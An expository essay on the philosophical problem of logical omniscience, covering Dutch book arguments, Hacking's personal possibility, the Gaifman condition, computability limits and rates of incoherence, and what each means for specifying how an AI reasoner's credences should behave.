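# Philosophical responses to logical omniscience as specifications for AI reasoners

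## Why probability theory demands certainty about logic

Logical omniscience means being certain of every logical truth and believing every logical consequence of one's beliefs. Probability theory, taken as an account of rational belief, requires it. No person is logically omniscient, and results in the theory of computation from the 1930s imply that no computer program could be. Since 1967 philosophers, and later computer scientists, have tried to describe agents who are uncertain about logic and who learn logical facts as they think. Most of them wanted to know whether someone is unreasonable merely for not having worked out a remote consequence of their own beliefs. Their answers also bear on what a developer could sensibly require of how an AI system forms and revises its beliefs.

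### Credences, axioms and bets

A credence is a degree of belief, given as a number from 0 to 1. Someone who is 80% confident of rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the axioms of probability in their usual form, as three conditions on credences:

1. No credence is below 0.
2. Every tautology (a sentence that is true by its form alone, such as "it will rain or it will not") has credence 1.
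3. If two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of the credences in each.

The best-known argument that rational credences must obey these axioms is based on betting and goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and Bruno de Finetti in 1937. Suppose an agent with credence *q* in a proposition treats *q* dollars as a fair price for a bet that pays $1 if the proposition is true and nothing otherwise, and will buy or sell at that price. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, an agent has credence 0.75 in a proposition and 0.30 in its negation, which add up to more than 1. The agent will therefore pay $75 for a bet that returns $100 if the proposition is true, and $30 for a bet that returns $100 if it is false. Exactly one of the bets pays, so the agent spends $105 to get $100 back and loses $5 whether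 or not the proposition is true.

A Dutch book is a set of bets like this, each acceptable by the agent's own credences but together guaranteed to lose money. Any violation of the probability axioms exposes an agent to one. In 1955, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse, that if an agent's credences obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at the agent's own prices guarantees a loss. An agent whose credences admit no Dutch book is called coherent.

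The argument is weak as a warning about money. The agent can decline to bet, and the philosopher Alan Hájek has pointed out that incoherent credences also allow sure gains, if the other party takes the wrong side of the same bets. Defenders therefore tend to treat the loss as a sign that an agent who regards each of those bets as fair has evaluated them in a self-defeating way. This is persuasive in the $105 example, because the bettor needs to know only the agent's two credences, and the agent could have found the mistake by adding two numbers.

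### Where omniscience enters

The second axiom, which requires credence 1 in every tautology, is more demanding than it looks. *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew 2020) gives the example of a beginning logic student who knows how to draw up a truth table and uses one to check Peirce's Law, (((p → q) → p) → p), which is a tautology. The student understands the formula but is unsure of it at first, and grows more confident as each of the four rows of the table comes out true. Neither the initial doubt nor the growing confidence seems irrational, yet the axiom requires credence 1 before the student has drawn the first row. A four-row table is easy to complete, but the number of rows doubles with every additional letter, so a formula with 100 different letters has a table of more than 10<sup>30</sup> rows.

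Many authors also state the axiom more strongly, to cover all logical truths or even all necessary ones. The third axiom extends the requirement of certainty to the consequences of whatever an agent is certain of. If A implies B, then B is true in exactly two mutually exclusive cases, one where A is true and one where B is true without A. The credence in B is therefore the credence in A plus the credence in B without A, which cannot be negative, so an agent must be at least as confident of a consequence as of the belief it follows from. For example, an agent who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic and of the definition of π must be certain of every digit of π.

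Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, asks for the 10<sup>100</sup>th digit of π. Most people will give each of the ten possible digits a credence of about 1/10, which seems the only sensible choice. Now suppose the digit is 7. An agent with a credence of 1/10 in 7 will sell, for 10 cents, a bet that pays $1 if the digit is 7, and will lose 90 cents. Since the digit follows from the definition of π, the agent loses 90 cents in every logically possible world. In general, an agent with credence *q* in a logical truth will sell a $1 bet on it for *q* dollars and lose 1 − *q* dollars.

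Nothing else is wrong with these credences, which are positive and add up to 1. A bettor who does not know the digit cannot exploit them, since buying all ten bets from the agent costs a dollar and returns a dollar. Only someone who already knows the digit can make a Dutch book against the agent. This case is very different from the $105 example, although both agents get the same verdict under the theorem.

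The verdict also has the odd implication that an agent who hasn't done the calculation can be coherent only by guessing the digit correctly. Suppose a bettor who knows the digit can place $1 bets for or against each of the ten possibilities, at the agent's prices. An agent with ten credences of 1/10 loses $1.80: 90 cents on the true digit and 10 cents on each of the nine false ones. An agent who picks a digit at random and becomes certain of it loses $2 if the guess is wrong and nothing if it is right. The first agent's credences match the available evidence, yet that agent is certain to be incoherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same difficulty for a sentence that the agent knows to be either a logical truth or a logical falsehood. A middling credence may be the reasonable response to the evidence, even though it guarantees a Dutch book.

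Whether an agent who violates the axioms faces a sure loss depends on what "sure" means. If a sure loss is one that somebody could foresee in the present state of knowledge, the agent may face none, because nobody may yet know the relevant truth. If it is a loss in every logically possible world, the Dutch book against the agent with the remote digit stands. For Ramsey, the fault was that a person open to a Dutch book values the same bet differently depending on how someone describes it. But a person can fail to notice that two descriptions pick out the same bet, so, as an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* concludes, Ramsey's standard makes it irrational not to recognise everything that follows from one's beliefs. Omniscience is then as much a premise of the argument as its conclusion. Pettigrew traces it to the choice of worlds in which to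 add up gains and losses. The argument yields certainty about logic if only the logically possible worlds count, and something weaker if others count as well.

### Savage's problem

Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern Bayesian statistics, pointed out in 1967 that a person who has to bet money on a remote digit of π can comply fully with the theory only by computing the digit, even if the computation costs more than the bet could pay. A theory of rational choice should not recommend such waste. Savage asked whether one could repair the theory by accounting for the cost of thinking within it, and suspected, but could not show, that this would lead to paradox. One obvious worry is a regress, because working out whether a calculation is worth its cost takes another calculation, which has its own cost.

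The philosopher Ian Hacking replied the same year. He took "possible" to mean possible as far as the agent has yet worked out, and he distinguished three situations that Savage's example conflates.

In one kind of case, the agent knows a method, but the method takes too much time and computing power. The digit of π is an example, since anyone can look up an algorithm that would eventually produce it. In another, the agent knows of no method. A mathematician in 1900 who had to bet on Fermat's Last Theorem was in this position. The theorem was true, so any credence below 1 in it was incoherent, but no procedure then known was certain to settle the matter, and Andrew Wiles did not prove it until the 1990s. Such an agent cannot weigh the prize against the effort of finding out, because it has no idea how much effort that would take.

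Some classes of questions have no general method for answering them. For example, no single procedure can correctly determine, for every sentence of first-order logic (the logic of "all" and "some"), whether it is a logical truth. This limit applies to the class as a whole, since for any one sentence, one of the two programs "print yes" and "print no" gives the correct answer. More computation helps with the digit of π, and a new idea helped with Fermat's Last Theorem, but neither would give an agent the certainty that the axioms require about every question in such a class.

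### Learning facts and learning logic

The axioms constrain an agent's credences at one moment. Conditionalization is the standard rule for changing them over time. When an agent learns E and nothing more, its new credence in H should equal its old credence in H given E, which is its old credence in "H and E" divided by its old credence in E. For a fair die, the credence in a six is 1/6 and the credence in an even number is 1/2, so an agent that learns the number is even should raise its credence in a six to 1/6 ÷ 1/2, or 1/3. Its credences in the odd numbers drop to zero, and the rest scale up in proportion.

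David Lewis found a Dutch book argument for this rule, which Paul Teller published in 1973. Suppose that an agent plans to move to 1/4 instead of 1/3 on learning that the number is even. Before the roll, a bettor sells the agent three bets, each at the agent's own price:

- $4 for a bet that pays $24 on a six;
- $4 for a bet that pays $8 on an odd number;
- $1 for a bet that pays $2 on an even number.

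The agent has paid $9. If the number is odd, the agent gets $8 back. If it is even, the agent receives $2 and then, at the new credence of 1/4, sells the first bet back for $6, which also makes $8. Either way, the agent loses $1. Bas van Fraassen observed that the bettor can arrange this only if the agent has settled on the deviant plan in advance. J. Dmitri Gallow added that the things the agent might learn must be mutually exclusive. If they overlap, even an agent who conditionalizes can be vulnerable to a Dutch book.

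The more important limit here is that conditionalization cannot represent learning a logical truth. If E is a logical truth, its credence is already 1, so the credence in "H and E" equals the credence in H, and dividing by the credence in E changes nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Bayesians ordinarily represent learning nothing as conditionalizing on a logical truth. By the standard rule, then, a mathematician who completes a long proof has learned nothing, and a physicist who discovers that a new theory implies a long-known fact has no reason to trust the theory more. Philosophers call the physicist's case the problem of old evidence.

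Uncertainty about tomorrow's weather is empirical, because an agent cannot settle it by thinking about what it knows today and has to wait and look. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows, which thinking alone could remove. The 10<sup>100</sup>th digit is an example, and so is the output of a computer program when one has its source code and its input in full but has not run it. De Finetti did not think the difference mattered to the person who is uncertain. In a 1974 preface, reproduced in Bayesian Spectacles' *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part III)*, he says that one may also be uncertain about matters open to computation or deduction, if one is unable or unwilling to make the effort. This seems right as a description of being uncertain, and people do bet on both kinds of question. But his own mathematics can represent only empirical uncertainty.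 It treats uncertainty as a spread of credence over logically possible worlds, and no such spread can represent doubt about something true in all of them.

Whether uncertainty is logical or empirical depends on what the agent knows, not on how the agent finds out the answer. Someone who runs a program and reads its output learns the answer by observation, but the uncertainty this removes is still logical.

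### Five tests for a specification

A model of rational belief can be good even if nobody lives up to it. Some Bayesians defend the probability axioms as an account of what credences should ideally be, and leave a separate theory to advise people who fall short. The ideal is achievable in some small problems. Pettigrew gives the example of deciding between two hypotheses about a coin after twenty tosses, where an agent can survey every hypothesis and every possible result, and the logical relations among them are plain. Statisticians write programs that do this kind of reasoning, and the axioms and conditionalization already serve as a specification for those programs.

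A specification is a requirement on a system's beliefs, stated precisely enough that the system can be built to meet it or tested against it. Once the system has to form beliefs about distant digits of numbers like pi, unproved theorems and the outputs of programs it hasn't run, it is no longer obvious that a given account of rational belief can serve as a specification. Five questions help to decide whether it can.

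1. **Can a program meet it?** A requirement that no program can satisfy gives an engineer nothing to build, however attractive it is as an ideal. Greco (2025), in *Humility and Complexity*, brings this complaint against a principle often linked to open-mindedness, that no coherent hypothesis should get probability zero: only a logically omniscient agent could follow it. It also matters whether a program can deliver the required credences outright or only approach them, and in how much time.

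2. **Does it constrain credences before a proof is found?** Most of the time a system has to act on conclusions that it has not proved. A rule that fixed credences only for proved and refuted sentences would allow a credence of 0.99 that the remote digit is 7, for no reason at all.

3. **Does it fix how to update when a logical fact is learned?** Two systems could agree in every credence today, complete the same proof tomorrow and come away with different views on everything related to it. Unless the requirement settles which of them has responded correctly, it leaves the system's reasoning from that point on unregulated.

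4. **Can an outsider check compliance?** A customer, an auditor or a regulator may see only the credences that a system reports, over a limited period. If compliance depends on some inner state that nobody else can inspect, or on what happens in the infinite long run, then no record of reported credences need ever reveal a breach.

5. **Against which bettors does it protect?** The agent who gave 0.75 to a proposition and 0.30 to its negation could lose money to anyone able to add. The agent with the remote digit could lose, except by chance, only to someone who knew the digit. Protection against every conceivable bettor would bring the demand for omniscience straight back, so any weaker requirement has to leave some bettors able to win, and a developer will want to know who they are and how much computing power they would need.

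## Full logical knowledge as an ideal, and why no program reaches it

Many Bayesians respond to the problem by keeping the axioms. They regard omniscience as part of perfect rationality and expect real agents to approximate it as closely as they can. Engineers often use targets like this. No factory produces zero defective parts, but zero is still the right target because anyone can count the defects and fewer is better. Logical omniscience would be useful in the same way if one could tell how far a system was from it and if getting closer were always an improvement.

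### Does perfect rationality include omniscience?

Smithies (2015) defends the ideal in *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience*. He has to explain why rationality would require knowing all of logic when it does not require knowing all the facts. A detective who follows misleading evidence to the wrong suspect, for example, may have reasoned perfectly. The philosopher Richard Foley objected that logical omniscience is no more a rational ideal than omniscience about everything else. Smithies replies with a thought experiment about a demon that makes false things seem true. Someone the demon feeds false sensory experiences gets the world badly wrong but may still be reasoning well. But if the demon makes contradictions seem true and the victim believes them, the victim has become less rational.

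David Christensen, another defender of the ideal, gives a more everyday example. Kelly knows that she is near a grizzly bear cub, and knows that anyone near a grizzly cub is in danger, but fails to put the two together. Cherry also knows that cubs mean danger but has no idea that Kelly is near one. Neither of them believes that Kelly is in danger, yet only Kelly has reasoned badly. Christensen argues that removing every mistake of Kelly's kind would, in the limit, produce logical omniscience. Cherry could be free of all such mistakes and still not know where Kelly is.

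Nobody can meet this ideal, but Smithies argues that a standard of rationality can apply even to someone who is unable to meet it. Some people with delusions cannot help their beliefs, and we still call those beliefs irrational. He separates a thin sense of "ought", used only to measure people against an ideal, from a thick sense, in which it is fair to blame them for falling short. The same choice can be right in one sense and wrong in the other. In one of Christensen's examples, a logician has proved a fairly complicated theorem, checked the proof several times, and is offered a bet of a house against a nickel that it is correct. By the ideal standard the logician should accept, since the theorem is certain, but by ordinary standards this would be reckless, because people who check proofs make mistakes. A developer would surely want an AI system to refuse such a bet unless something much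 more reliable than the system had checked the proof.

Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, argues that omniscience is not part of the ideal. "Ideally rational" might describe an agent in a simplified theory, one that leaves out limits of memory and speed as a physics exercise leaves out friction. The simplification makes the theory easier to work with, but it gives us no reason to believe the theory's absurd implications. Or the phrase might describe someone who always obeys every norm of rationality. Dogramaci sees no reason why such a person would have unlimited memory or computing power, because "calculate faster" is not a norm of rationality. Similarly, nobody ought to be like an ideally fast and relentless counter of jellybeans, who would know the number in every jar.

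Dogramaci also explains the grizzly case differently. He follows Gilbert Harman, who warned against cluttering the mind with pointless conclusions. Dogramaci holds that people must draw a conclusion only if they are, or ought to be, interested in it, and only if it follows simply or they recognise that it follows. Kelly should be interested in whether she is in danger, and she could work that out in a single step. Most logical truths are of no interest to her and would take many steps to reach. Dogramaci points out that even if Smithies is right that everyone has justification to believe all of them, this might only permit people to believe them, not require it.

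This argument is persuasive about people, though Dogramaci admits that it rests on an intuition about the word "rationality". That intuition matters less for a specification, because a developer can sensibly require a program to calculate faster, whether or not we call that rationality, and could ask for omniscience too. A shortage of computing power is not the only obstacle to omniscience. Pettigrew derives it for agents who can compute without using any resources, but no amount of computing can settle every sentence about numbers.

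### The Gaifman condition

The axioms of probability link the credence in "A or B" to the credences in A and in B, but they barely constrain credences in claims about "some number" or "every number". An agent could be certain that each particular toss in an endless series will land heads, and still give credence 0.5 to the claim that some toss will land tails. Applying the axioms any finite number of times would not reveal a mistake. In 1964 Haim Gaifman proposed a condition that rules out such credences. The credence that some number has a property must equal the limit, as *n* grows, of the credence that at least one of the numbers from 0 to *n* has it. It follows that the credence that every number has the property is the limit of the credence that all the numbers up to *n* have it. The agent in the example must then give credence 0 to the claim that some toss will land tails.

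The Gaifman condition is attractive because it lets an agent learn general claims from their instances. Suppose an agent starts with credence 0.1 that all ravens are black, and credence 0.11 that the first thousand are. After it sees a thousand black ravens, conditionalization raises its credence in the general claim to 0.1 ÷ 0.11, or about 0.91. Under the condition, the agent's initial credence that the first n ravens are black falls towards exactly 0.1 as n grows, so its credence in the general claim after seeing n black ravens rises towards 1. This works only if the general claim starts with a credence above zero, since conditionalization can never raise a credence of zero.

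Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, wanted credences like these for automated reasoning. Their requirements included agreement with deductive logic wherever the credences are 0 or 1, Bayesian learning from evidence, and growing confidence in true general claims. They proved that credences with all these features exist and showed how to construct them mathematically. They also found that an agent cannot satisfy the Gaifman condition while giving positive credence to every logically consistent sentence, although the condition is compatible with a weaker form of open-mindedness.

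The difficulty comes when the general claims are about numbers. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* greater than 2, satisfy *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> = *c*<sup>*n*</sup>. Anyone can check a single case by arithmetic, so an agent that respects arithmetic is certain of each case and of any finite number of cases together. The Gaifman condition then requires it to be certain of the theorem, whether or not anyone has proved it.

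The same reasoning works for every sentence of arithmetic, one layer of quantifiers at a time:

1. Calculation settles any sentence without quantifiers, such as "7 × 8 = 56", so its credence is 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false.
2. If a "some number" claim about such calculations is true, a particular number makes it true, so the credence is 1. If it is false, every finite list of cases has credence 0, and by the Gaifman condition so does the whole claim.
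3. An "every number" claim is the negation of a "some number" claim, so its credence is 1 or 0 as well.
4. The last two steps apply again to claims with another layer of quantifiers, such as "for every number there is a larger prime", and so on without end.

The agent therefore gives credence 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one. Gaifman and Snir state this consequence openly in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness* (1982), which studies a language of arithmetic with added terms for empirical matters such as coin tosses. In their framework, mathematics is the same in every possible world, and only the empirical matters vary.

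Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that no formula in the language of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. (A formula about numbers can be about sentences because sentences can have code numbers.) With such a formula, one could construct a sentence that was true exactly when the formula did not pick it out, which is a contradiction. Arithmetic can describe what any program does, so if a program could compute credences that satisfy the Gaifman condition, "the program gives this sentence credence 1" would be a formula that picks out exactly the true sentences. Tarski's theorem rules out that formula, so no program can compute those credences.

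The same argument shows that credences satisfying the condition are not even limit-computable, which is a much weaker requirement than being computable. A credence is computable if a program that always halts can calculate it to any requested precision. It is limit-computable if a program's successive guesses approach it, even if there is no way to tell how close the current guess is. The argument still applies because arithmetic can also describe the limit of these guesses.

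Gaifman and Snir avoided the problem by asking only whether the credences in simple empirical sentences, such as "toss 13 lands heads", were definable in arithmetic. Those credences fix all the others. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, object that this defeats the purpose of including arithmetic, which was to have usable credences in mathematically complex claims. They also show that removing the Gaifman condition from the framework requires dropping the assumption that implies it, namely that every possible world contains the ordinary numbers and nothing else.

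### A weaker way to learn from instances

The useful part of the condition is that an agent should become confident of a true general claim as it checks more and more cases. Will Sawin and Abram Demski worked on this requirement at a 2013 workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, which released their theorem with *New report* (2014). The theorem concerns a program whose credences converge. If the limits are coherent in a few plausible ways, and the program comes to believe every true claim of the form "every number passes this check", then it must come to disbelieve some true claims that are only slightly more complex.

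One claim of the more complex kind is "program P halts on every input", which means that for every input, P stops after some number of steps. If the claim is false, P runs forever on some input. Then "P has not stopped after *n* steps on that input" is true for every *n*, the agent comes to believe this, and its credence that P always halts must fall to 0. So all false claims of this kind end up at 0. If all the true ones stayed above some fixed level, say 1%, a program could sort the true from the false by checking whether the agent's credence settled above or below 0.5%. But a standard result in computability theory shows that no program can sort these claims correctly, even if it may revise its answers as often as it likes. Some true claims must therefore end up with credences below 1%, and the same argument works for any other level.

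So after unlimited thought, a reasoner of this kind would be almost certain that some programs sometimes hang when in fact they never do. This is a serious drawback of learning from instances, and it affects the kind of question a software developer might ask.

### Respecting proof instead of truth

A developer might require credences to respect only what is provable, and not truths that are unprovable. Mercier and colleagues consider this requirement for Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. An agent must give credence 1 to everything provable from the axioms. Whenever the axioms prove that two sentences are not both true, its credence that at least one is true must equal the sum of its credences in each. The requirement no longer includes the Gaifman condition or the assumption about which numbers exist.

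Some credences that meet this requirement are limit-computable. One way to construct them is to go through the sentences of arithmetic in a fixed order, accepting each one unless the axioms and the sentences accepted so far refute it, and otherwise accepting its negation. A program cannot always determine whether a refutation exists, but it can accept a sentence provisionally, keep looking for a refutation, and revise its decision if it finds one. Each decision eventually stops changing. Giving credence 1 to the accepted sentences and 0 to the rest satisfies the requirement.

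The agent is certain about everything, and its opinion on a question that the axioms leave open depends on the order of the list. If the list starts with "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent", the agent accepts it, because Kurt Gödel proved that Peano arithmetic, if consistent, cannot refute that sentence. Conditionalization also has no effect on the agent, because its credences are all 0 or 1. Mercier and colleagues fix this last defect by starting several such lists from different empirical assumptions and averaging the results, so that the agent can learn from evidence.

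They then prove that no program can compute credences that meet the requirement. The proof supposes that such a program exists and uses it to do something impossible. The credences in the first sentence on the list and in its negation add up to 1, so at least one of them is above zero. A program can find one that is above zero by calculating both to greater and greater precision, and it then writes down the sentence or the negation accordingly. The credence in what it has written is the sum of two others, the credence that it holds along with the second sentence and the credence that it holds along with the second sentence's negation. Since that sum is above zero, at least one of the two is above zero, and the program finds it in the same way and writes down the second sentence or its negation. It continues like this through the whole list.

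For every sentence of arithmetic, the program has now written down either the sentence or its negation. It has never contradicted the axioms, because anything the axioms refute has credence 0. It has therefore produced a complete and consistent extension of Peano arithmetic, which no program can do, by J. Barkley Rosser's 1936 version of the incompleteness theorem. So the program for the credences cannot exist.

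A program also cannot give lower bounds that converge on such credences. Because the credences in a sentence and its negation add up to 1, a lower bound on one gives an upper bound on the other, and together the bounds would let the program compute both credences to any precision. The program can only guess in the limit, revising its guesses so that they eventually converge on the right credences. Mercier and colleagues consider this useless for finite beings and compare it with statistics, where many methods are also guaranteed only in the long run. Statisticians usually know something about how fast the error shrinks as the data accumulate, whereas here nobody can say how far off the current guess is. An auditor has the same problem, since any finite record of a system's guesses is consistent with the system eventually reaching the right credences.

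### Finite cases

The impossibility results depend on infinitely many sentences and on quantifiers over the numbers. They don't apply to a system limited to finitely many sentences built from "and", "or" and "not", because a truth table settles every question about such sentences. Such a system can be coherent in principle, but incoherence can be hard to spot. Suppose an agent gives credence 0.8 to each of three claims: that A and B have different truth values, that B and C do, and that A and C do. Any two of these credences are coherent together, but at most two of the three claims can be true, because there are only two truth values. If the agent pays $0.80 for a bet on each claim that returns $1 if the claim is true, it spends $2.40 and gets back at most $2.

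Checking a longer list of credences means looking for a probability distribution over the rows of the truth table that gives each sentence its stated credence. The table soon becomes too long to go through row by row. In 1988 George Georgakopoulos, Dimitris Kavvadias and Christos Papadimitriou proved that this problem is NP-complete. A proposed solution is therefore quick to check, and a fast method for solving every case would give a fast method for every other problem whose solutions are quick to check.

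If the credences are coherent, there is always a suitable distribution that uses at most one more row than there are sentences on the list, so someone who already has those rows can verify coherence quickly. Determining coherence is hard even when the list contains only one complicated formula, with credence 1. That credence is coherent exactly if some row makes the formula true, and finding out whether such a row exists is the original NP-complete problem.

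Many practical cases are much easier than the worst case, and a system can limit itself to small groups of sentences. But if a system were required to be fully coherent over a large body of beliefs, neither it nor its auditor could count on being able to check whether it met the requirement, unless every NP-complete problem has a fast solution.

### Coming as close as possible

Since no program can comply exactly, a developer might ask a system to be as close to omniscient as it can. Smithies himself doubts that closeness should be measured by how near credences are numerically to the ideal ones. Suppose someone receives a list of 50 theorems and 50 negations of theorems, all so complicated that the person can do no better than chance at telling them apart. Credences that happened to lean the right way would be closer to the ideal, but the only reasonable credence in each sentence is 0.5.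 He proposes judging closeness by the quality of the reasoning behind the credences. That seems right, but the standard would then depend on reasoning inside the system instead of credences an outsider can record, and someone else would have to define "better reasoning".

In the late 1990s the statisticians Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane and the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld developed a numerical alternative. It measures how much an opponent could make an agent lose for sure, relative to the size of the bets. The agent with credence 0.75 in a proposition and 0.30 in its negation loses $5 for sure on two $100 bets. The total stake is $200, so the rate of loss is 2.5%, and no other choice of bets gives a higher rate. Other versions divide the loss by the most the agent could lose on the separate bets ($105) or the most the opponent could lose on them ($95), which gives rates of 4.8% and 5.3%.

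When the rate is calculated by dividing by the total stake, it is also the smallest amount by which the agent must be willing to change each credence to become coherent. Here, lowering both credences by 0.025, to 0.725 and 0.275, makes them add up to 1. An incoherent agent can also take on a new question without becoming more incoherent, if it can find the nearest coherent credences and use the answer they give.

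In *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019) propose these rates as a guide to uncertainty about logic and mathematics, in reply to Savage's question of how one can learn by merely thinking. The measure reflects such learning. In the example of the remote digit of π, the true digit is 7. An agent with credence 1/10 in each digit has a rate of 90%, because an opponent who buys the bet on 7 gains 90 cents for each dollar staked. If a calculation raises the agent's credence in 7 to 0.9, the rate falls to 10%.

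But the measure is a poor guide for an agent who hasn't done the calculation. Someone who picks a digit at random and becomes certain of it has a rate of 0 if the guess is right, which happens one time in ten, and 100% otherwise. The average is 90%, the same as for the agent who spread credence evenly, so a developer who scored systems this way would not favour honest uncertainty over a wild guess. Squared error does favour the even spread, which has a total of 0.9² + 9 × 0.1² = 0.9, while the guesser averages 1.8. Whether "as close as you can" rewards sensible behaviour therefore depends on how one measures closeness.

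The benefit of reducing incoherence also depends on how the agent does it. Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel have studied when a partial reduction brings part of the benefit of full coherence, and found that only some ways of reducing incoherence do. If we measure both incoherence and inaccuracy by squared distance, an agent who moves in a straight line towards the nearest coherent credences becomes more accurate in every possible world. Moving from credences of 0.75 in a proposition and 0.30 in its negation to 0.725 and 0.275 cuts the total squared error from 0.1525 to about 0.1513 if the proposition is true, and from 1.0525 to about 1.0513 if it is false. An agent who moved to 0.2 and 0.8 instead would be just as coherent, but its error would rise to 1.28 if the proposition is true.

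This is good advice for an agent that can find the nearest coherent credences. For the remote digit, finding them requires already knowing the answer. There is also no general method for calculating the distance to them. Suppose a system gives credence 0.5 to a single sentence of arithmetic. Its rate of incoherence is 50% if the axioms prove or refute the sentence, and 0 if they do neither. A program that could always calculate the rate could therefore tell which sentences the axioms prove or refute, and no program can do that.

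A tester can still calculate the rate for a short list of sentences by counting only the logical relations the tester has written down in advance. The agent with credences of 0.75 and 0.30 in a proposition and its negation fails such a test, since everyone knows how the two are related. If the only relation listed for the ten claims about the digit is that exactly one of them is true, the agent with ten credences of 1/10 is perfectly coherent.

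## Hacking: possible means not yet ruled out by the agent

Ian Hacking's *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967, reprinted in 1988) bases the tester's list of logical relations on what the agent itself knows. A personal possibility is a state of affairs that the agent has not yet ruled out, even if it is logically impossible. An agent that has not calculated the 10<sup>100</sup>th digit of π has ten personal possibilities for it, although only one is logically possible. If the agent gives each a credence of 1/10, no set of bets at its prices loses money in all ten cases, so the agent is coherent.

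### Bets on sentences

Hacking first changed when the bets pay. In the usual argument, a $1 bet on a logical truth is worth a dollar from the start because it pays in every possible world. Hacking's bets pay only when someone finds out the truth, so someone who bet on Fermat's Last Theorem in 1900 would have had to wait until the 1990s for the money. An agent that sells such a bet for 60 cents before the truth is known could not have recognised that it was sure to pay a dollar.

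He also attached credences to sentences instead of propositions. Philosophers often treat a proposition as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. All logical truths are then the same proposition, so nobody could be certain of one and doubtful about another. But they are different sentences, and an agent can have a different credence in each. Pettigrew repeats an objection from David Chalmers, that creatures without language have credences too. The objection matters little for an AI system if its users learn its credences by asking it about sentences.

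### What counts as knowing

For Hacking, a sentence is possible for an agent if the agent does not know it to be false. He used "know" in what he called the examiner's sense. An examiner gives marks for what a candidate can produce, and a candidate can know p, and know "if p then q", without producing q. If agents automatically knew the conclusion of every such inference, they would be logically omniscient again, because long proofs are made of short steps.

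With this notion of possibility, two of the three probability axioms become weaker:

1. An agent must give credence 1 to a logical truth only if it knows that the sentence is one.
2. Its credence in "p or q" must equal the sum of its credences in p and in q only if it knows that p and q cannot both be true.

The student with the truth table for Peirce's Law may therefore doubt the formula before starting, but not after completing the fourth row.

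Under these axioms, the standard rule about consequences still holds for every consequence that the agent knows about. Suppose an agent knows that A implies B, that is, that A and not-B cannot both be true. Its credence in "A or not-B" must then be its credence in A plus its credence in not-B. If it also knows that exactly one of B and not-B is true, its credence in not-B is 1 minus its credence in B. No credence can be more than 1, so its credence in A plus 1 minus its credence in B is at most 1, which means it must be at least as confident of B as of A.

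Elga and Rayo's *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021) argues that this creates a difficulty. In a chain of sentences where each implies the next, an agent that is at least as confident of each sentence as of the one before it must be at least as confident of the last as of the first. Suppose a student has read the hundred steps of a proof on separate slips of paper, in a random order, and knows every step but has never put them together. The student does not know, in the examiner's sense, that the first line implies the last, yet the axioms still require at least as much confidence in the last line as in the first.

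A bettor can enforce this without having drawn the inference either. Suppose an agent is certain of p, knows that p and not-q cannot both be true, and gives q and not-q credence 0.5 each. The bettor sells it a $1 bet on p for $1 and a $1 bet on not-q for 50 cents. The bettor collects $1.50 and will pay out at most $1, since only one of the bets can win. So the agent must be certain of q even if it does not know q.

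The difficulty arises only for steps that the agent knows. An agent with an algorithm for the digits of π must still calculate a long series of intermediate results to reach the remote digit, and each result is a further sentence that it learns only by calculating. A system with a large store of facts and rules would face a heavier burden, since it would have to keep its credences consistent along every chain of inference in the store, including chains it had never followed.

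### From personal possibility to God's knowledge

Hacking listed six theories that differ in whose knowledge, and how much of it, rules out possibilities. They range from personal possibility, where only the agent's own knowledge counts, to a theory where God's knowledge rules out everything false. Under that theory, only the actual world is possible, so a coherent agent has to be certain of every truth, including what tomorrow's weather will be. The standard theory is between these extremes and rules out whatever is inconsistent with the agent's knowledge, whether or not the agent has noticed the inconsistency.

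Pettigrew argues that the possibilities used to judge an agent's rationality should be those the agent has not ruled out. If only the actual world counted, it would be irrational to back any horse that went on to lose, which confuses the rational choice with the best one. Counting everything that could have been true is also too strict. Stokely Carmichael and Kwame Ture were the same person, and many philosophers hold that one person could not have been two. On that view, a bet that pays only if Carmichael was a protégé of the activist Ella Baker and Ture was not is certain to lose, but someone who has never heard that Carmichael changed his name could take it without being irrational. For Pettigrew, being rational means doing one's best with limited resources and from a limited point of view, and he sees no reason to treat ignorance of logic differently.

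Smithies would say there is a reason, since he thinks a person who believes contradictions reasons worse than one who only has misleading evidence. That may be true of plain contradictions, but it is much less convincing for the remote digit of π, where nine of the ten possible answers contradict the definition of π and nobody can see which nine.

### What a calculation is worth

An agent that is already certain of every logical truth gains nothing from calculating. Elga and Rayo illustrate how odd this is with a story in which Moriarty will explode a bomb unless Watson answers a hard logic problem by noon, which is seconds away. Moriarty has left the answer on a note within reach. Watson may obviously look at the note, but the standard theory treats him as already certain of the answer, so even the slight effort of looking would be a waste.

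In Hacking's theory, thinking can have a value that one can calculate. His example is a competition to compare two products of five-digit binary numbers, such as 10111 × 10010 and 10101 × 10100. The agent must say whether the first product is larger, the second is larger, or the two are equal. It gives these answers credences of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the prizes for a correct answer are $2, $2 and $4 respectively.

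If the agent guesses that the first product is larger, it has a 0.4 chance of winning $2, which is worth 80 cents. Guessing the second answer is worth the same, and so is guessing the third, at 0.2 × $4. If the agent calculates first, it will give the right answer, so its expected prize is 0.4 × $2 + 0.4 × $2 + 0.2 × $4, or $2.40. Calculating therefore adds $1.60 to the expected prize. If each step costs 25 cents, the calculation is worth doing if it takes six steps, which cost $1.50, but not if it takes seven, which cost $1.75.

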